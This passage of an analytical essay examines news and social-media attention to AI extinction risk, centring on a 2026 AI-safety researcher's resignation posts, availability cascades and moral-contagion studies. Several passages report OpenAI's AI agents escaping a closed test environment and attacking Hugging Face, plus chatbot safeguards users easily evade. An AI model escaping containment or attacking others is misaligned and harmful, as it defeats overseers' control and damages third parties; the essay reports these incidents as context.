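The existential articles number about 1,180, less than 3% of all the AI articles collected. The smaller shares are approximate, because the model put about 15% of a test sample of 1,060 effects into a clearly wrong category. The existential share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%. It was higher in right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%). Because the study pools almost three years of data, it cannot show whether the share jumped in mid-2023.

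The same researchers used different categories for six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of South African articles about AI's negative effects, compared with 25.1% of Israeli ones. In the United States, 20.0% of articles covered AI system failures. That is much more than the 7.2% for existential risk in the larger study, but this category also includes ordinary faults, such as chatbot safety rules that users can easily get around. Left-leaning American outlets tended to write about such faults, and right-leaning ones about extinction or the loss of human control.

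Articles in the same category could also make opposite complaints. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-leaning American outlets and 24.9% of those from left-leaning outlets. Right-leaning outlets objected to chatbots biased against conservatives and to Google's Gemini depicting America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour and a facial recognition error that led to the arrest of a pregnant woman.

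*Method, Mind, and Morality* looked for recurring themes in 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts up to April 2023. A program grouped words by how people use them, and the researchers named the groups. The Twitter group "Existential Risk" included "take over", "singularity" and "wipe out". The closest newspaper group, "X-risk Campaigns", included "doomsday" and "autonomous weapons", which suggests that journalists often encountered the subject through organised campaigns. Newspapers generally gave relatively more space to products such as smart home devices, while Twitter users gave more to social and political issues. The tweets end a month before the extinction statement, so they miss the height of the 2023 wave.

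### The tone of the coverage

Whether coverage of AI became gloomier depends on the measure. In *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, Paluch (2026) used word-counting software to score 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets. The emotional tone became slightly more negative over the seven years, but language about the future became more positive. Between the month before ChatGPT's release and the month after, Paluch found no reliable overall change in either measure.

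This is compatible with the increase in danger language that Ryazanov and colleagues found. They followed coverage for six months, long enough to include the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google. Articles can also contain more warnings and more excitement than before. Paluch included only articles with the exact phrase "artificial intelligence", which would leave out some stories that mentioned only ChatGPT.

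João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises their argument that "hype" is too simple a term for this coverage. They prefer "mediated technological drama", in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over AI, and journalists take part in the story as well as report it. All three papers commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. They also treated AI's arrival as inevitable and only its course as uncertain. Magalhães thinks that this served the interests of large technology companies and that journalists should have given more space to people calling for radical resistance.

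That argument helps explain how extinction can be prominent in the debate while taking up so little of the news. A journalist can compare AI to the atomic bomb in one sentence of an article about regulation or competition between companies. Readers may remember the comparison even if a researcher classifies the article under another topic.

### Cycles, a rising floor or real events

Attention to AI in general has dipped without returning to its earlier lows. The number of articles in the three American newspapers fell after 2019, but even during the 2021–22 dip it was substantially higher than in the early 2010s, and it surged in 2023.

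It is less certain that attention to extinction risk in particular has settled at a higher level after each wave. The Nexis search and the count of apocalypse articles both show far more attention in 2023 than in 2015, but neither shows how much remained afterwards. The view counts for Leike's and Sharma's posts don't show a steady rise either.

There is little evidence of a fixed cycle like the one Downs described, in which people lose interest once they see what a solution would cost. During the dip before ChatGPT, journalists were disappointed that AI did so little, and hardly any of them wrote about the cost of controlling it. Attention recovered when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which millions of people could try for themselves.

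Events explain the timing of waves of attention much better than their size. Coverage grew sixfold after the release of ChatGPT, and the July 2026 letter followed an apparent escape by two AI models. Leike, Sharma and a third researcher all left leading AI companies with public warnings about safety, but the third researcher's post, which passed 100 million views in September 2026, drew more than 16 times as many views as Leike's. Lichtenberg points out that more senior people had been making much the same argument since 2023.

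## How one resignation became world news in September 2026

The third researcher was Jacob Coxon, who was 27. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns from enormous amounts of text. He had been at Anthropic for four months and, according to the AI newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, had never posted on X before. On the evening of 8 September 2026, Pacific time, he announced his resignation on X in seven short posts. Within about two days, US senators, British politicians and the country singer Sheryl Crow had responded.

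### From 8 to 16 September

Coxon wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people, and the self-improving kind would help to build its own successors. He wrote that people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" within a few years, and that senior staff sound calmer in the press than in private. In his account, Anthropic's staff understand the danger but expect everyone else to act irresponsibly, so they feel they must build superintelligence first. He thought US companies could agree to slow down, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

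Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, answered the same night. He wrote that "Jacob is correct" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger put the chance of that happening within ten years at more than 10%. In his view, Anthropic was doing what it could but still had no plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote that more senior employees are generally more worried. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) notes that Marks was posting in a personal capacity.

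The *Wall Street Journal* ran an exclusive story alongside the posts. The next day Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from a high valuation of the company, although he still had equity in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would lead to skipped steps later. He told Fox News presenter Bret Baier that countries had no choice but to cooperate, in an interview that The Daily Wire reproduced in part.

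Politicians from both US parties had joined in by the afternoon of 9 September. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Democratic senator Chris Murphy described a "blind race to build a death machine first". Republican senator Ted Cruz, a strong advocate of beating China at AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, an article for public relations staff, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators on 16 September with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra.

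Anthropic took longer to reply. A spokesperson said the company had long been open about AI's benefits and risks and was building models with strong safeguards. The blogger paddo (2026) recounts in *I Agree With Jacob* that by 13 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had gone further, saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" while publishing a plan to keep building. At OpenAI, Sam Altman and other leaders had warned a few days before Coxon's posts that AI was entering a frightening phase. On 9 September Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board and wrote that superintelligence without better alignment could mean a permanent loss of control.

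Coxon answered questions on X on 15 September. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed his answers from Business Insider in *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026). He blamed Anthropic for largely starting the recent race toward self-improving AI, and said its leaders distrusted the Chinese and US governments too much to believe that negotiation could work. The report also quotes Amodei's defence to CNN that if Anthropic moved too slowly, the wrong people would end up controlling the technology, which would also make disaster more likely.

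### How far the posts travelled

News reports tracked the growing view count on Coxon's resignation. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, called the resignation perhaps the first AI warning to reach the mainstream.

| When | Views on X | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight, 8–9 September | Nearly 76 million | ContentGrip |
| 9 September | Over 115 million | Axios |
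| About 36 hours after the posts | 142 million | Axios |
| Afternoon of 10 September | Over 150 million | Forlini |
| 13 September | 169 million | paddo |

The count reached almost nine-tenths of its final figure in less than two days. Over the next three days it rose by at most 19 million, or about 6 million a day. That is a much steeper decline than Igarashi and colleagues found for Wikipedia pages about deaths and disasters, where attention fell by a third a day. People kept talking about the subject, but by then they were mostly reading other people's articles and posts about it.

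Lichtenberg is wrong to treat the views as "over 100 million accounts", because X counts repeat views by the same user. Likes give a firmer minimum for the number of accounts reached, since an account can like a post only once. The Algorithmic Bridge reported over 700,000 likes at 140 million views, or about one like for every 200 views.

By 13 September, Coxon's post had 28 times as many views as Jan Leike's 2024 resignation post, which had 6.1 million. The fairest comparison is with Mrinank Sharma's February 2026 post, because both posts' views were counted over about the same length of time. Sharma's post reached about 1 million views in 48 hours, and Coxon's passed 150 million in slightly less, a ratio of about 150 to 1.

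The three messages differed more than these comparisons suggest. Leike's best-known line was about OpenAI putting products ahead of safety. Sharma's letter, according to Tech Brew (2026), had footnotes, raised concerns about "interconnected crises" beyond AI and announced a plan to study poetry. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI safety researcher, gave a warning closer to Coxon's in January 2025. Fortune (2025) quotes Adler calling the race to build human-level AI "a very risky gamble" and saying that no company had a solution to alignment. But Coxon wrote more explicitly that AI could kill everyone and gave a date, which may partly explain why his message reached more people.

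### The availability cascade

In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how a belief about risk can grow through repetition. They called the process an availability cascade, a chain reaction in which a claim seems more plausible because people meet it more often. The name refers to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Applied to September 2026, the process looks like this:

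1. Someone makes a claim that most people cannot check. Coxon's concerned machines that do not exist yet, and he published no internal documents.
2. People look at who else believes it. Hubinger and Marks agreed in public, which gave readers with no opinion of their own a reason to take the claim seriously.
3. Agreeing becomes good for a person's reputation, or silence becomes bad for it. A senator who ignored the warning on 9 September might have looked careless, whatever that senator privately thought.
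4. Each endorsement repeats the claim. Reports about the senators carried it to people who had missed the original posts, and some of them then repeated it too.

Kuran and Sunstein distinguished between learning from other people (step 2) and yielding to social pressure (step 3), but the two are very hard to tell apart from outside. Cruz may have changed his mind, or noticed that voters were frightened, or both.

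Learning from others can go wrong even when everyone is sensible. Suppose each person gets a private hint about whether a danger is real, and each hint is right two times in three. The first two people both get hints that it is real and say so. The third person's hint points the other way, but two hints outweigh one, so the third person also says the danger is real. Everyone afterwards faces the same two hints and reasons the same way. A hundred people may end up agreeing on the basis of only two hints.

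A cascade of alarm works the same way whether the claim is true or false, but it starts more often when the danger is real. In the example, the chance that the first two hints both point to danger is 4 in 9 if the danger is real and 1 in 9 if it is not. Lichtenberg's claim that true and false warnings spread this way equally easily is therefore slightly too strong. Once a cascade has started, further agreement adds no evidence, so the posts' 169 million views are not evidence for or against Coxon's claim. Hubinger's reply does add some evidence, because he knows the field and had presumably formed his estimate earlier, but he and Coxon worked at the same company and may have drawn on the same conversations.

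Critics complained that Coxon had given people nothing to check. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said he had revealed no non-public information about either company, as Forlini reports. If the critics are right, readers had to rely even more on the reactions of others, and cascades spread most easily when people do that.

### The social amplification of risk

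Kuran and Sunstein's theory explains how a belief grows. The social amplification of risk, a framework that Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed in 1988, also covers how organisations handle a warning, including how they can weaken it. Kasperson's group borrowed the idea from electronics, where an amplifier can strengthen or weaken a signal.

The process starts with an event that seems to be evidence of a danger. On 8 September, that event was the news that a researcher had resigned from Anthropic. Nobody was hurt, but the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, still logged the resignation in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards as *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026).

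The signal then passes through "amplification stations", which can be individuals, campaign groups, news organisations or government agencies. Each one chooses what to pass on and may add something, as Hubinger did with a number. Axios called the warnings vague and "impossible to validate or appraise" but still urged members of Congress to pay attention to them. Forlini, who covers AI for *Fortune*, describes a smaller station, a group chat of reporters who cover other subjects, in which a friend asked what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse".

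Other commentators played down the alarm. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, thought anxiety about AI was rational but called the ten days of conversation after the resignation "absurd and irresponsible".

People and institutions then respond, and their responses have further effects. Kasperson and colleagues compared these effects to ripples that spread from the people first involved to a company, its industry and eventually other places. Coxon named two companies, but politicians in two countries were soon discussing rules for the whole industry. ContentGrip points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a possible valuation of about $2 trillion, so a public disagreement about safety mattered to investors too.

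"Amplification" can sound like a claim that people overreacted, but nobody can judge that without knowing how large the danger is, and informed people disagree enormously about it. Hubinger's estimate was above 10% within a decade. The newsletter Interconnects puts the chance of complete extinction so low that it "isn't worth discussing", though it takes AI-caused disasters such as attacks on infrastructure seriously. In a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, which Nolan cites, the typical answer was 5% for extinction or something similarly severe.

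The framework also fits almost any outcome. Sharma's resignation fits as a signal that the stations weakened, and Coxon's as one that they strengthened, but nobody could have used the framework to predict which would be which. Studying one famous event makes this problem worse, because people pick the event for its size and then find reasons for its size. Bryce and colleagues (2025) instead examined 20 years of US risk news. A record that long can include hazards that hardly anyone noticed, and without those for comparison, nobody can tell which features of the Coxon case mattered.

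### Why this warning spread

A good explanation has to account for why the wave came in September 2026 rather than in 2024, and why Coxon set it off but Jakub Pachocki did not. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a blog post on the Sunday, two days before Coxon resigned. According to Nolan, he called the race toward self-improving AI risky and favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. Pachocki was far more senior than Coxon, and the public mood can hardly have changed in two days.

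Recent incidents help explain the timing. During a test, OpenAI's AI agents had broken out of their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Coxon's posts mention the attack, and Forlini thinks it gave the public a tangible example of AI going rogue. Interconnects suggests that the attack and OpenAI's solution of a famous problem about fluid flow had made people more receptive to warnings than before. The July letter from employees of AI companies complicates this explanation, because it also followed a reported escape by OpenAI models yet caused no comparable alarm, even though it had more than 1,300 signatures by September. However, more details of the attack came out after July, so the public knew more about it by September.

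Anger about data centres may have made people more inclined to think badly of AI companies. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 77% worried about higher electricity rates and 64% said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing. Over the summer, the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania both moved to pause or restrict data centres. Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) reports that by mid-August Amodei was already answering critics who said his warnings had fed a "growing backlash".

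But opinion on data centres was already turning in February, when Sharma resigned, and Sharma's resignation post spread far less. Researchers could test the idea by checking whether interest in Coxon's resignation was higher near disputed data centres. Until someone does, the main evidence for a link is that the shift in opinion and the interest in Coxon's resignation came in the same year.

Confirmation by a current employee may better explain why Coxon's warning in particular spread so widely. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* says that Hubinger's support made it "vastly more explosive". ContentGrip argues that the colleagues who agreed in public were a bigger public relations problem for Anthropic than the critic who left. A company can portray someone who leaves as disgruntled, but that is much harder when the head of the relevant team says the same thing and stays.

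Hubinger's number was not new, since Hinton had already given a 10–20% chance of extinction and Amodei had spoken of a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Pachocki was a serving insider too, so that status alone was not enough to make world news. Unlike Pachocki's essay, the news about Coxon and Hubinger combined a resignation, a blunt claim that everyone could die, and a colleague who agreed and gave a percentage.

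Giving up his shares made Coxon more credible, but it cannot explain why his posts spread early on. He disclosed that he had given them up in the Axios interview, and the posts already had more than 115 million views when Axios published it.

Some critics thought the whole wave was staged. Thorne (2026), in *The Birth of a Panic*, published by the conservative site PJ Media, quotes the physicist Andrew Côté's view that nearly every recent moral panic is "a politically funded operation". The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) argues more narrowly, in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, that Coxon had feared AI long before joining either company and chose his moment with help from people in effective altruism, a movement in which many work on extinction risk. Goertzel accepts that the fear seems heartfelt.

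Interconnects reports that Coxon arranged the *Wall Street Journal* story before posting. Its author suspects, without offering proof, that Coxon also told campaign groups in advance and asked them to spread the word. The same day, Joe Rogan's podcast released an episode in which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave another stark warning. Interconnects still concludes that this was "opportunistic media coordination" and that nobody involved, including Coxon, expected the result. Such coordination resembles the work of the people Kuran and Sunstein called "availability entrepreneurs", who deliberately try to start cascades to advance a cause. These people can be entirely sincere.

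Planning a launch is different from creating an audience artificially. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of AI companies, replies that no fake grassroots campaign can get more than 100 million views in a day, because if one could, the AI industry would have a better image. It cites an industry-linked group whose marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat. This suggests that money and organisation are not enough, though it doesn't prove that a campaign could never work, since an industry message may be less interesting than a warning of extinction. People who resign from AI companies often contact journalists first, and if that were the main cause of the attention, several other resignations would have received as much.

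Luck probably mattered as well. A post can take off because a few large accounts happen to share it early or because X's software shows it at a busy time. Coxon had never posted before, so he is unlikely to have had many followers of his own to start with. A rough model shows how much small differences can matter. Suppose that each share of a post leads on average to *R* further shares. As long as *R* is below 1, one initial share eventually produces a total of

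*T = 1/(1 − R)*

shares, including itself. If *R* is 0.80, the total is 5. If *R* is 0.993, the total is about 143, almost 29 times as many. An increase of about a quarter in people's readiness to pass something on would then be enough to produce a gap like the one between Leike's views and Coxon's. The values are invented, and X's software also shows posts that nobody has shared, but the lesson probably holds for any message that spreads from person to person.

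If so, no single cause had to be 28 times as strong as anything present in 2024. The Hugging Face attack, distrust of AI companies, Coxon's blunt wording and Hubinger's reply could each have raised *R* a little. Of these, the attack most likely explains the timing, and Hubinger's reply most likely explains why Coxon's warning spread so much further than Pachocki's. X could test the effect of Hubinger's reply with hourly view counts and a record of which accounts brought in new viewers. His support mattered a great deal if views jumped after he replied, but much less if the posts were already spreading just as fast.

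### From late September to November

On 28 September, almost three weeks after Coxon's posts, CNN published the report by Shammas on parents' fears. By then the story had moved from the resignation to whether children would live to grow up. Attention to a single death or disaster usually fades in about two weeks, so this story lasted longer than most, although one article is a poor measure of how much coverage remained.

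The evidence for October and November consists of scattered events, with no count of articles or searches to show how attention changed between them. On 11 November the popular author Rutger Bregman published an essay titled *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026). When Anthropic began selling shares to the public on 19 November, more than 100 people rallied in San Francisco to demand that it ban self-improving AI, and police arrested four of them, according to Gazetteer SF. Some people still cared enough to protest, but the share sale gave them a new occasion. Daily search counts from August to November, using the same terms throughout, would show whether interest was still declining slowly from its September peak or had died away and returned with new events.

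## How moral and emotional language spreads

When Jacob Coxon wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", he described a danger and accused particular people of recklessness. Moral-emotional language uses words that express both a moral judgment and a feeling, such as "shameful" or "evil". Several large studies have found that posts containing such words spread further, though other researchers doubt that the words are the cause. Most of this research is not about AI.

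### Words and reposts

The best-known evidence comes from Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*. They collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, and counted words from a list of moral words and a list of emotional words. A word on both lists, such as "hate", counted as moral-emotional. They estimated how retweets changed with each extra word from these lists, after allowing for differences such as the tweeter's number of followers.

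Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with 19% more retweets in tweets about gun control, 17% more in tweets about same-sex marriage and 24% more in tweets about climate change, an average of 20%. These increases multiply, so three such words would be associated with about 73% more retweets (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.73). Words that were only moral or only emotional had weaker and less consistent effects.

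Positive moral-emotional words sometimes spread more than negative ones. In tweets about same-sex marriage, many of them celebratory, each positive word was associated with 92% more retweets and each negative word with 13% fewer. For climate change, negative words were associated with 31% more retweets, and positive words had no reliable association. Sad language was associated with fewer retweets on all three subjects. If debate about AI follows this pattern, the words that spread most will depend on the mood of the discussion, and condemnation will spread more during a scare than during the launch of a popular product.

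Brady and colleagues also estimated each user's politics from the accounts they followed. For gun control and climate change, moral-emotional words increased retweets more among people on the poster's side than among opponents. A post can therefore be shared widely while reaching mainly people who already agree with it.

*The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* summarises one explanation, which is that people share posts with moral and emotional language to reinforce their group's identity. Such language also attracts their attention, and likes and ranking software strengthen both tendencies.

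### Whether the words cause the sharing

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, repeated the analysis on six other collections of tweets, 380,471 in all. They also ran a deliberately absurd version, counting the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet.

| Subject of the tweets | Change in sharing per moral-emotional word | Change in sharing per X, Y or Z |
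|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | +15% | +8% |
| #MeToo | −9% | +13% |
| Mueller report on Donald Trump and Russia | +28% | +12% |
| 2016 US election | No reliable change | +1% |
| Brexit referendum result | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Women's March | No reliable change | −11% |

Moral-emotional words were associated with more sharing in only two of the six collections. In the COVID-19 tweets, this association disappeared when Burton and colleagues controlled for the same features of tweets and their authors as the 2017 study. The three letters were associated with more sharing in four collections, and in five, counting them predicted sharing better than counting moral-emotional words alone.

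People presumably don't share tweets because they contain a Z. The number of Zs may reflect something else, such as length, since longer tweets contain more of every letter. Moral-emotional words could likewise reflect something else, such as how important the news is. Burton and colleagues accepted that the effect of these words on sharing "may very well exist", and noted that laboratory work seemed to support it, but argued that correlations in large collections of tweets could not establish it.

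They also questioned the word lists. A model using the 2017 lists matched human judgments of moral expression well in #MeToo tweets but did little better than chance in a collection of hate speech. This matters for the debate about AI because the lists count "kill" as a moral-emotional word. When Evan Hubinger said that "AI could kill all humans," he was making a prediction and blaming nobody, but a word count would treat his statement as moral language.

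Two of the original researchers announced a combined analysis of the available studies in April 2021 (Hendrix, 2021, *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook & Twitter*). Brady, Rathje and colleagues published the full version in 2025 as *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*. They first repeated the 2017 study with 849,266 new observations, following a plan they had registered in advance, and found 15% more sharing per moral-emotional word. They then pooled 27 studies from five laboratories and found an average increase of 12%, with a margin of error from 6% to 19%. An entry in FORRT's replication database, *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, quotes a slightly different version of the abstract that gives 13%.

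Across many studies the average effect is positive, though smaller than the original 20%. This is a good answer to the complaint that the effect appears in some collections and not in others. It is a weaker answer to the problem exposed in the letters, because pooling many correlations gives a more precise correlation, but something else about the posts could still be causing the sharing.

Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, replaced the word lists with a language model that judged whether tweets had moral content. Tweets with moral content were shared more in seven of the nine collections from the 2017 and 2021 studies, including #MeToo, where the word lists had shown a decrease. But the project is unfinished, and it measures moral content in general, whether or not it is emotional. Its claim that language models find much larger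 effects than word lists is also doubtful, because the word-list figures appear to combine results for moral-emotional words with results for purely moral ones.

Even if moral-emotional words do cause more sharing, they cannot explain much of the attention Coxon received. His resignation post had 28 times as many views as Jan Leike's from 2024. If each moral-emotional word increased sharing by 20%, a gap that size would require about 18 extra words, and at 12% it would require about 29. No short post has room for that many, though the calculation is rough because views and retweets are different measures.

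### Negative words in headlines

The causal evidence is stronger for headlines, because Upworthy, an American news site known for click-bait, ran experiments on its readers. It showed visitors different headlines for the same story at random and recorded which ones they clicked. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, obtained 22,743 of these experiments and analysed the 12,448 that met their criteria. Those covered 53,699 headlines, which Upworthy had shown more than 205 million times.

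In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", increased the click rate by 2.3%, while each positive word reduced it by 1.0%. The average headline drew clicks 1.39% of the time, so one negative word would raise that to about 1.42%, or three more clicks for every 10,000 times the headline appeared. That is a very small gain for one story but could matter to a site that publishes thousands.

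Showing headlines at random rules out differences between stories and between readers as explanations for click rates. It does not isolate the effect of a single word, because Upworthy's editors rewrote whole headlines. In one experiment, two headlines differed in much more than their number of negative words. One asked readers to imagine being raped at work, and it got more than four times the click rate of the other, which asked people who supported the troops to give up 12 minutes.

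Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2025) report in *Response to Replication Report "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"* that another team exactly reproduced the key results of their original study and found that they held up under other methods of analysis. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, 2025), a study of 43,932 headlines, concludes that words about group identity add to the effect of negative words. A headline that sets "doomers" against "tech bros" would have both kinds of language.

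Headlines can also make a cautious statement sound alarming. *VET* (Morris, 2026), a paper on how people talk about AI, discusses the 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Some signers may have meant only that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long time, but headlines implied that credible authorities thought extinction might be near.

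### How readers judge other people's anger

Readers of political posts tend to think the writers were angrier than the writers say they were. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023) used software to find tweets about contentious American politics in 2020. Within 15 minutes of each tweet, they messaged the writer to ask how outraged he or she had felt while writing it. Other people then read the tweets and guessed how outraged the writers had felt.

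Readers' guesses of how outraged authors felt were about 0.6 points too high on a scale from 1 to 7 in each of three rounds. Readers did not overestimate happiness. People who spent more time following politics on social media overestimated outrage more, although the correlation was weak, at about 0.2. The study could not fully determine whether authors write more angrily than they feel or readers see anger that isn't there. Some authors may also have played down their anger when a university research account asked about it.

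The researchers then built two news feeds from these tweets. The people tweeting in both feeds had reported the same average outrage, but earlier readers had overestimated it much more in one feed than in the other. Six hundred people each saw one feed and rated how outraged the network was as a whole. The average rating was 5.8 for the feed where outrage had been overestimated more and 3.5 for the other.

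In a further experiment with 1,200 people, the feed with the overestimated tweets made outraged posts seem more acceptable. It also increased perceived affective polarization, which is dislike of the people on the other side rather than disagreement with their views. Participants rated the network's warmth towards its political opponents at 16 on a "feeling thermometer", compared with 48 for the other feed.

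Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found that an error had duplicated some data in the first three studies, corrected it, and still reproduced all the reported effects. One remaining problem is that the two feeds contained different tweets, so participants may simply have responded to wording that really was angrier. Calling their response a mistake depends on trusting what the tweeters said about their own feelings.

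If the same thing happens in the AI debate, people who fear extinction and people who want faster progress may each overestimate how much the other side despises them. Those who do may be less willing to talk, or may respond with the hostility they expect.

### How approval changes what people write

Likes and shares also affect the writer. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. About half of the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court, and the rest about staff forcibly removing a passenger from a United Airlines plane. The researchers trained software on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation, together with blame or a wish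 to punish.

When the likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, that user posted 2–3% more outraged tweets on the next day they tweeted. The estimate controls for how much the user tweeted overall and for likes and shares on their other tweets. In two experiments with 240 people on a simulated Twitter, approval also led to more outrage, which makes it more likely that approval is the cause.

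The effect was smaller for people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked. Users in politically extreme networks, where outrage was common, also responded less to approval. Brady and colleagues suggest that those users were following the norms around them instead. This points to a connection with the 2023 experiments, because if readers overestimate how much outrage is normal in their network and conform to that estimate, the network will become angrier.

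Coxon had never posted on X before September 2026, so approval for earlier posts there cannot explain his wording. Such approval could have affected the people who later argued about him, especially those with little experience of posting about AI. No experiment described here followed the same people from writing a post, through its spread and readers' reactions, to their next post, so the full loop remains a reasonable inference from studies of its parts.

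PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online but doesn't always inspire people to sign* describes a study of 24,785 Change.org petitions and more than 1.2 million posts that linked to them. As the title indicates, outraged posts spread further but didn't always bring in more signatures. An outraged post about AI may therefore reach a large audience and still do little for the campaign behind it.

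### "Doomers" and "accelerationists"

People who disagree about AI may be disagreeing about several separate questions. Morris's VET framework divides these into three: valence (how good or bad AI is thought to be), effectiveness (how well it works) and trajectory (how fast it will improve, spread and change society). Morris uses them to describe four common narratives in the United States.

| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory | An example Morris gives |
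|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Very positive | Strong | Fast | Sam Altman's essay "The Gentle Singularity" |
| Doom | Very negative | Strong | Fast | Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| Denial | Very negative | Weak | Slow | Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's *The AI Con* |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" |

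The table shows some agreements that are easy to miss in an angry argument. Hype and Doom both treat AI as powerful and fast-moving but differ over whether that is good. Doom and Denial are both hostile to AI but disagree about almost everything it can do.

Labels for people hide differences between their views. Suppose three people put the chance of human extinction from AI at 1%, 10% and 95%. They can ask each other what evidence would change those numbers. If the first calls the second a "doomer", the label groups the second with the third and suggests a gloomy temperament more than an estimate. Some people call themselves "accelerationists", but as an insult the word can similarly misrepresent the first person, who may have thought carefully about the risk and found it small. Both are then likely to defend their character instead of discussing their estimates.

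Critics who think AI does not work well also use moral language. Bender and Hanna call AI a "con", and the psychologist Gary Marcus has written that generative AI "was a scam". People can test whether a chatbot gives reliable answers, but calling AI a "con" or a "scam" also accuses someone of lying.

Such accusations matter if they are true. Coxon wrote that senior staff at AI companies sound calmer in the press than in private. If so, their honesty is a proper subject for public debate, and no estimate of extinction risk would settle that debate. But accusations about motives become a problem when they replace answers about risk, because a company's honesty or dishonesty does not establish how large the danger is.

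Morris's categories have some of the same faults as the labels. "Doom" and "Denial" are unflattering names, and Morris argues that all four narratives exaggerate. The framework doesn't sort views by probability, so Doom includes both Yudkowsky, who thinks extinction is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence, and Geoffrey Hinton, who has given probabilities of 10%, 20% and 50%. Morris also warns that Doom narratives may lead the public to overestimate "extremely low-probability events", which assumes an answer to the question the camps are arguing about.

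The framework works better for sorting claims than for sorting people. Altman and Dario Amodei both wrote essays that Morris lists as Hype, and both signed the 2023 extinction statement that Morris discusses under Doom. Morris illustrates the categories with chosen examples and does not test whether different readers would sort the same texts the same way.

Morris suggests that Normalcy gets less attention because media amplify extreme and negative messages, and cites the 2017 study of tweets and the 2023 study of headlines. This explanation is plausible, but neither study was about AI. There is little direct evidence about hostility in the AI debate. Paluch scored the emotional tone of news articles, Ryazanov and colleagues counted phrases about danger, and *Method, Mind, and Morality* grouped tweets by theme. Those results do not show how much the camps dislike each other or whether hostile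 posts about AI spread further than calm ones.

Researchers could find out by running the outrage software from the 2021 study on posts about AI from before, during and after September 2026. They would first have to check its results against human readers' judgments, because it was trained on tweets about other disputes, such as Kavanaugh's nomination. They would also need to separate fear of AI from anger at people, which a general measure of negative tone would combine.

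### The attack on Sam Altman's home

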